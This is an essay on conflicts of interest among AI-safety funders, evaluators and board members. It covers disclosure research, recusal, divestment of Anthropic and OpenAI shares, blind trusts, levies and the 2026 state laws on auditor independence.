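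These rules apply to people who receive public money. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), a criminal statute in the United States Code, covers the federal officials who award it. An official may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if she knows that she, her spouse or her minor child has a financial interest in it. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts as taking part. She can get a waiver only if she fully discloses the interest and obtains a written decision in advance that it is too small to be likely to affect her work.

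| | Coefficient Giving | Federally funded health research | Federal officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | Staff, family, partners, close friends and others | Researcher, spouse and dependent children | Official, spouse, minor children and organisations the official serves |
| Who chooses the remedy | Legal team, with leadership | The researcher's institution | The statute, unless an exemption or waiver applies |
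| Must the person withdraw? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, by default |
| What the public can learn | The general policy | The interest and its approximate value | Waivers, on request |

Coefficient's policy covers friendships, which the two federal systems largely leave out. This is sensible in a field where friends often fund each other's work. The policy is weaker than the federal systems on recusal and much weaker on disclosure to outsiders.

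A strict recusal rule also needs a limit, because almost any grant for AI safety could affect Anthropic somehow. Without one, an officer married to an Anthropic engineer might have to withdraw from everything. The federal statute avoids this by requiring a close causal link between the decision and the financial interest, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an official explanation. Under a similar test, the officer could probably still handle a grant for a mathematics workshop, but she could not handle an investigation of Anthropic or a campaign for a law aimed at it.

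### Directors and trustees without shares

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced similar rules for the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the new company at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The cap addressed a common weakness of recusal by ensuring that enough directors without a stake remained to make the decision.

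The announcement did not clearly cover a spouse's stake. That mattered for at least one director, Karnofsky, who was on the board when his wife, Daniela Amodei, acquired OpenAI equity.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no equity in the company, so they don't have to recuse themselves from votes because of shareholdings. But according to Time, Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees, so the rule against owning equity did not make those five fully independent of management.

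A rule about directors' shares also doesn't address the shares that investors and employees hold. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity campaigned successfully for his return. The directors could vote without considering their own money, yet were unable to uphold their decision against people who had a great deal to lose.

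### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure is meant to let listeners allow for a speaker's bias. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment that tested whether listeners can do this. Some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who had studied the jar closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, and so did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators were told how they were paid.

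Advisers who were paid when estimators guessed high recommended higher figures than other advisers did, and went higher still when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. Disclosure left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off.

*Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes two common explanations for why disclosing a conflict can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects listeners to discount what she says may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that being honest about the conflict gives her some freedom to act on it. Listeners, meanwhile, have to guess how much a conflict has affected the advice, which is difficult without expertise in the subject.

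The invented foundation shows how hard it is to adjust for a disclosed conflict. Suppose the programme officer, whose husband works for the developer, values the $3 million investigation at $2.9 million and tells the chief executive about her marriage. He should approve the grant if he thinks the marriage has lowered her estimate by more than $100,000, or about 3 per cent of it, but he can't work out from her disclosure whether it has.

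Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found more encouraging results when they let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better on people who can still avoid a stake, such as a safety researcher deciding whether to accept shares from a developer, than on people who already have one, as Daniela Amodei's husband did.

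*‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* reports mixed evidence on how patients respond to disclosure. When American researchers posted letters to patients disclosing their doctors' conflicts, the patients felt more able to judge how the conflicts might affect their care, but their trust in the doctors did not change overall. Among those who still remembered the letter three months later, about a fifth said they trusted the doctor more. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, mostly about financial advice, people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict, even when the advice was good and served their interests. But trust rose in a medical example where the doctor had advised against a test that would have earned a fee.

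Karnofsky's position was similar when he disclosed his wife's shares and said he would support a pause, although saying so was unlikely to harm his interests soon. The fall in trust matters too, because people may unfairly discount a researcher's correct warning about a model's dangers if she owns Anthropic shares.

Grantmaking also differs from the coin-jar experiment in ways that favour disclosure. The estimators saw one piece of advice they could not check, whereas a chief executive can ask for a second opinion and readers can compare a funder's claims over many years. An officer who knows that colleagues will review her work may exaggerate less.

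Disclosure rules do not seem to make conflicts much rarer. The American Psychiatric Association adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for the experts revising its manual of mental disorders. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012) reports that nearly 70 per cent of the task force still had financial ties to drug companies, compared with 57 per cent for the previous edition. Some of the rise could reflect fuller reporting. *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids* describes a committee's search for studies of whether disclosure in leaflets and other aids for patients reduces biased decisions. The committee found no direct evidence either way, but recommended keeping disclosure.

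This recommendation is easier to defend if disclosure also helps people who study bias. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* argues that precise disclosures would let researchers measure how different kinds of conflict affect results and correct for them statistically. AI-safety funders could supply the same sort of data. One disclosure that a grant officer's husband works for a developer is of little use to a single reader, but someone with 500 such disclosures could check whether conflicted officers treat proposals differently.

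### Where recusal stops working

Recusal handles the conflict of interest from the officer's marriage much better than disclosure does. She tells her manager as soon as the proposal arrives, and an officer who doesn't report to her takes over. She doesn't read, rank or approve the proposal, or discuss it with colleagues. Because the other officer makes the estimate, the chief executive no longer has to guess how much the marriage has changed it.

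Recusal works less well for people at the top. If Karnofsky had withdrawn from the OpenAI grant in 2017, his staff would have had to decide it, knowing that their boss lived with two of OpenAI's researchers and expected to join its board. An outside reviewer would have been more convincing, as long as Karnofsky did not choose the reviewer.

Recusal does not work when the foundation itself owns the shares, because everyone who could take over the decision, including board members, works for or governs the conflicted institution.

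The federal statute leads to the same result because it covers the financial interests of any organisation an official serves as a director, trustee or employee. If the foundation adopted that rule, its whole staff and board would have to withdraw from the decision. A waiver would be hard to justify because a $4 billion stake is clearly substantial.

Whom the rule covers depends on the funder's legal structure. If Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares, the rule would cover its directors and staff. It would not cover Coefficient Giving's programme officers, who work for a separate organisation, even though they depend on Good Ventures for most of their budget. It would cover Cari Tuna if she still chairs both, as she did in 2025. Her recusal would help, but the programme officers would still know they were spending Good Ventures' money. The rule would leave nobody at the OpenAI Foundation,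 which has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI, to make any grant that might affect the company.

Research universities also face this problem because they own shares in companies whose products their staff test. The University of Maryland's *Procedures on Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service Funded Research* mention a committee for institutional conflicts as well as one for individual conflicts. A safety funder could set up a similar committee, which would at least make someone responsible for checking whether the funder has a conflict. But if all the members came from the funder, they would have the same conflict as everyone else there.

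### What a grant page could say

A funder that cannot withdraw from a decision can still describe its position honestly. If the invented foundation approved the $3 million grant, an adequate disclosure on the grant's web page might read:

> On 30 June the foundation owned shares in the developer worth about $4 billion, or 40 per cent of its assets. It is not allowed to sell them before May. This grant pays for an investigation that could raise or lower the value of those shares. Our programme officer for AI has a spouse who works for the developer and owns between $1 million and $5 million of its shares. The officer told us on the day the proposal arrived and took no part in assessing it. Another officer, who does not report to her, recommended the grant, and the chief executive approved it. Neither of them owns shares in an AI developer or has a close friend or relative who works for one.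 Both work for the foundation, so neither is independent of its financial interest in the developer. The foundation cannot change or delay the evaluator's report.

This disclosure protects some privacy because it names neither the officer nor her husband, though colleagues would recognise them. It gives the foundation's stake as a proportion of its assets, which readers will find more useful than a precise sum. The federal ranges rise in steps of $50,000, so it would take about 80,000 of them to reach a $4 billion holding. The disclosure also explains how the grant could affect the shares. A statement that the foundation "has investments in the AI sector" would leave that out, and would be true of almost any endowment with an index fund.

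Even a page like this is seriously limited because foundations publish pages for the grants they make, not for the critics they reject. The foundation could partly fix this by publishing each year how many proposals it received that might have hurt the developer and how many of those it rejected, with the same figures for its other AI proposals. It would need to sort the proposals into these groups before deciding on them, because otherwise it could leave awkward ones out of the count. Different rejection rates would not prove bias, but they would give an outside reviewer a reason to read the files.

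## Divestment, firewalls and money from elsewhere

After disclosure and recusal, the hypothetical foundation still owns $4 billion of shares. Reducing the conflict further would require the foundation to change what it owns or who spends its money, or someone else to pay the evaluator. Five measures could do this, and each removes a different part of the problem.

| Measure | What it removes | What is left at the invented foundation |
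|---|---|---|
| Giving the shares to a charity | The donor's personal gain | The charity's own interest in the share price |
| Blind trust | Knowledge of whether the shares are still there | Everything, until the trustee has had a chance to sell |
| Sale and diversification | The financial interest itself | A little indirect ownership, and any marriages or friendships |
| Firewall on recipients | The link to one grantee | The $4 billion stake and its effect on other grants |
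| Money from people without stakes | The evaluator's dependence on the foundation | The foundation's conflict in all its other decisions |

### Giving the shares away or hiding them

The donor who gave the hypothetical foundation its shares can no longer profit from them. But the critical investigation would still cost the foundation an expected $2 million, and the programme officer's budget still depends on the share price.

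Moskovitz and Tuna took the same step. Their spokesperson said they had moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The transfer achieved that, but it was not divestment, which means disposing of the stake that creates the conflict. The shares apparently went to the couple's own foundation, and the couple still supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving's work on AI. Giving the shares to an unrelated hospital would have removed AI-safety grantmakers' interest in Anthropic's share price.

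The transfer did reduce the tax on an actual sale. An early investor who sold at a huge profit could owe nearly a quarter of that profit in federal tax, whereas an American charity would owe little or nothing.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what is bought or sold. This can work for a politician with forty ordinary investments, who after a few years has little idea which of them he still owns. It works badly for a foundation that puts in $4 billion of one well-known stock, because the staff know what went into the trust and can look up the price. During a lock-up, they also know that the trustee can't have sold. Under American ethics rules, an asset that a federal official puts into a blind trust therefore still counts as the official's until the trustee reports that it has been disposed of or is nearly worthless.

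A blind trust becomes more useful once the trustee is free to sell. Suppose the staff think there is a 60 per cent chance that she still holds all the shares and a 40 per cent chance that she has sold them all. The loss they should expect from the investigation is then:

0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million

The trust has removed two-fifths of the financial incentive, but only because the trustee may have sold the stake. The foundation could have removed nearly all of the incentive by selling the stake openly.

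### Selling, fencing off or letting others pay

Suppose the foundation sells its shares and puts the $4 billion into a fund that tracks the world's stock markets. If the developer makes up 1.5 per cent of the fund, the foundation still owns $60 million of it indirectly. The investigation, which has an expected effect on the developer's value of −0.05 per cent, would cost the foundation:

0.0005 × $60 million = $30,000

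The investigation is worth $500,000 more to the mission than it costs, so a loss of $30,000 should not affect the decision. A programme officer whose husband works for the developer would still have to withdraw from the decision.

A firewall could bar the foundation from funding anyone who examines the developer. This would protect the evaluator's reputation, but the foundation would have to withhold the $3 million, which is what a foundation trying to protect its shares would want to do. A better option would be to give an outside panel $30 million for scrutinising AI developers and accept whatever the panel chose. The foundation would still decide whether to give the panel more later, and its shares could still influence its grants for research and advocacy.

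Paying the evaluator out of the foundation's other $6 billion would not reduce the conflict of interest, because a damaging report would lower the share price whichever account the money came from.

If a funder with no AI shares pays for the investigation, the evaluator no longer depends on the foundation, so the foundation's conflict matters much less to that evaluator. It still matters to groups that struggle to find other funders, such as campaigners for a pause.

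### The argument for selling

The case for divestment has four premises:

1. A funder with a large stake can gain or lose from what its grantees do.
2. Selling the stake ends that interest.
3. Outsiders can check a sale more easily than they can check a funder's impartiality.
4. The sale costs the funder's mission less than it gains in trust and better decisions.

Few people would dispute that a large stake in a developer gives a funder an interest, even though most single grants barely affect the share price. Selling the shares ends only that interest, and the funder may still work at the developer or be married to someone who does.

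Sales of listed shares are fairly easy to check. US law requires a listed company's directors and top executives to report trades in its shares within two business days, and Good Ventures has named its listed stocks in its tax filings. Ordinary employees don't have to report their holdings publicly, so they would need to offer proof such as a brokerage statement, which is better evidence than a promise to be fair.

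Most of the disagreement is about the cost of selling, which gives up any later gains that could have paid for safety work. Recent history makes this objection look strong. When Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion, and it listed nine months later at about $1.5 trillion. Ignoring dilution, someone who sold $1 million of shares at the February valuation missed out on $2.9 million in gains.

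A past rise in Anthropic's share price is a poor reason to expect another. The price already reflects what other investors think of the company's prospects, so a shareholder should expect to lose by selling only if she understands those prospects better than they do. Some safety donors may understand them better, because they expect AI to advance faster than most investors do. They could still replace their Anthropic shares with shares in a broad set of AI companies. That would keep much of their investment in AI progress and reduce their stake in one developer, though an industry-wide pause would still cost them money.

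Another objection to divestment is that a safety-minded owner would lose her votes by selling. This applies to few of the holders discussed here. Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation could sell most of their ordinary shares and keep control through their special stock, and an outside investor with less than 1 per cent of a company has little influence to lose.

Before November 2026, employees could also say, largely correctly, that they had nowhere to sell their shares, because they had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. This was less true for big investors, since FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its whole Anthropic stake in 2024.

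This objection mostly no longer applies now that the shares are listed. The lock-ups end in 2027, by May for most employees and in the autumn for the founders, and after that they can choose whether to keep their shares.

Holders can commit before then to selling their shares. American securities rules let insiders adopt a written plan to sell fixed numbers of shares on a schedule. Such a plan helps protect employees from accusations of selling because of something they learned at work. A foundation could publish a similar plan to sell a twelfth of its stake each month from June 2027. Its grantees would then know when the conflict was due to end.

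### What selling a tenth would achieve

An engineer with 10,000 Anthropic shares had about $876,000 of stock at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November 2026. Selling a tenth would bring in about $88,000 before tax. If the price then fell by 10 per cent, she would lose about $79,000, compared with $88,000 if she had sold nothing, so her conflict would be almost as large as before. She could easily sell the rest too, because 10,000 shares are too few to affect a market that absorbed 980 million at the listing.

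The invented foundation would have to sell much more than a tenth. To be sure of approving the investigation even if it cared as much about a dollar of share value as about a dollar of benefit to the mission, it would need a stake *S*, in millions of dollars, such that:

3.5 − 0.0005 × S > 3, so S < 1,000

It would therefore have to sell at least three-quarters of its $4 billion stake.

A tenth of the OpenAI Foundation's $190 billion stake is $19 billion. OpenAI is still unlisted, but it raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, so the Foundation could probably find buyers over time. A large sale might lower the price, especially if investors saw it as a loss of confidence.

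The sale would do little for the Foundation's role as an overseer. A 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $1.71 billion instead of $1.9 billion, so it would have nearly as much reason to worry about delaying a model. But it could transform the Foundation's grantmaking. If the Foundation invested the proceeds elsewhere and spent 5 per cent a year, it would have:

0.05 × $19 billion = $950 million

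That is almost the $1 billion a year it had planned to spend. It could keep making grants at roughly that level whatever happened to OpenAI's share price. If it gave the $19 billion to a charity with a separate board, the people choosing those grants would also have no endowment of OpenAI shares to protect.

### Other ways to pay evaluators

Governments can fund evaluations without owning shares in AI developers, so evaluators don't have to wait for their donors to sell. Governments can also pass laws that force developers to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute already helps fund METR. But Berger told Semafor that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy should build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has funded. He may well be right, but he has an interest in this view because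 he runs a philanthropy that does this work.

Governments also have secondary interests. A government that wants its country to lead in AI, or that buys a developer's models, may not welcome a report that holds the developer back. It could also cancel an evaluator's contract after an election.

A levy would make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose their evaluators. Each large developer would have to contribute to a neutral body, which would hire the evaluators. Similarly, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its funding from fees they pay. The cost to the AI industry would be tiny. A charge of 0.1 per cent on the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised at its listing would have produced about $81 million, more than the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months.

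The difficulty is deciding who runs the neutral body, because if developers appoint its board, they can still influence who examines them. Since a levy would raise more money as the industry grew, the body might also have a mild interest in growth, but it would have no reason to prefer one developer to another.

Donors can also combine their money in a pooled fund. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has separate funds for causes such as AI safety and invites donors who want to give over $250,000 a year. In a typical pooled fund, the donor picks the cause and the staff pick the grants, so no donor can choose a friendly evaluator or drop a critical one. But the staff still want donors to give again. If most donors worked for Anthropic, the staff would know that a harsh report on the company might upset them.

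A fund could limit this problem by taking no more than a fifth of its money from people with stakes in any one developer. It could also require donors to commit for several years, so they can't stop paying after a report they dislike.

An endowment would protect an evaluator even more. A $75 million endowment that spent 4 per cent a year would pay for a $3 million investigation annually. A donor with a stake could provide the money once, and the evaluator would never have to ask for a renewal.

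### Auditors' independence in the 2026 laws

Three state laws and a White House agreement from 2026 deal with who may check AI developers' safety practices.

| | Must developers use an outside auditor? | Main test of independence | Payment by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Allowed, but not tied to results |
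| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | Reasonable pay allowed |
| California SB 813 | No | No operational or management dependence on the developer | Market rates, not tied to results |
| White House accord | The signatories promise to | None in the wording the press quoted | Not mentioned there |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). Its audit requirement covers developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that earlier laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

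The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not define "financial interest" in its list of definitions, but the term surely includes shares. An evaluator that accepted Anthropic stock from an engineer would therefore probably have to sell it before auditing Anthropic. An evaluator that took cash from someone with billions of dollars of Anthropic shares could apparently audit the company, because the financial interest belongs to the donor. The auditor must report any conflicts among the people who worked on the audit, but that requirement doesn't mention donors.

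California's AB 1405 has a broader test, which covers audits of the controls that developers need to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must turn down the work if any financial, business, employment or other tie to the client seems likely to compromise its judgement. Heavy dependence on a donor who owns much of the developer could count. The state agency that keeps the register can add its own standards, so it could decide whether such dependence counts.

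AB 1405 also stops auditors from reviewing systems they materially designed for the client. They may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A METR researcher who had just left Anthropic might therefore have to sit out an audit of her old team's work. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans this only during the audit, so a reviewer can still hope that a mild report will help her get hired later.

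SB 813 comes closest to dealing with donors. It lets California designate "independent verification organizations", which must report each year any changes in their funding sources that are relevant to their independence, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also consider whether they depend operationally on the company they are assessing. This requirement could become a problem for an evaluator that relies on free tokens, as METR does.

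The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls SB 813 a voluntary framework, and no developer has to use a designated organisation. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early version, courts would have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final law drops the presumption, which weakens that incentive but also gives developers less reason to seek verification at all.

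All three laws allow a developer to pay its auditor, though METR does not accept such payments in cash. None of the laws clearly prohibits an auditor from depending on donations from the developer's shareholders.

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House AI accord in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but the passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't explain what would make one independent. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor, and the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The companies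 that hire the auditors may therefore also decide how strict the audits should be.

### Proposals to the donors, and their replies

The most direct request for divestment came in 2024, when a reader asked Karnofsky whether his wife might sell her Anthropic shares. He replied that she had no current plan to give up all of them.

Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, gave less demanding advice in February 2026, urging organisations that might benefit from Anthropic money to prepare for more press attention and start investing in "high-integrity conduct", according to Transformer. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover which donors a charity should turn down.

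Kaufman argued in December 2025 that donors should consider giving sooner, because each dollar would matter less once Anthropic's wealth reached the same charities. His reasoning applies less to groups that Anthropic's employees are unlikely to support. If critics such as PauseAI get little of the new money, a donor without a stake could still make a large difference to them in 2028.

Coefficient Giving has responded to concerns about its dependence on a few donors mainly by seeking more donors. WFTV reported that Berger said he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming expansion of philanthropy. He also told Semafor that he did not think Coefficient had "the same personal stakes" as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be true of its staff, but it doesn't address the shares that its main donors gave away.

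Neither Coefficient nor Moskovitz and Tuna seem to have promised to sell those shares by a certain date, name the nonprofit that holds them, or let outsiders choose which evaluators to fund. Coefficient could afford to give an outside panel $20 million a year, which is 1 per cent of the $2 billion it was on track to give away in 2026. The firmest commitment so far has come from a recipient, METR, which turns down donations from employees of leading AI companies.
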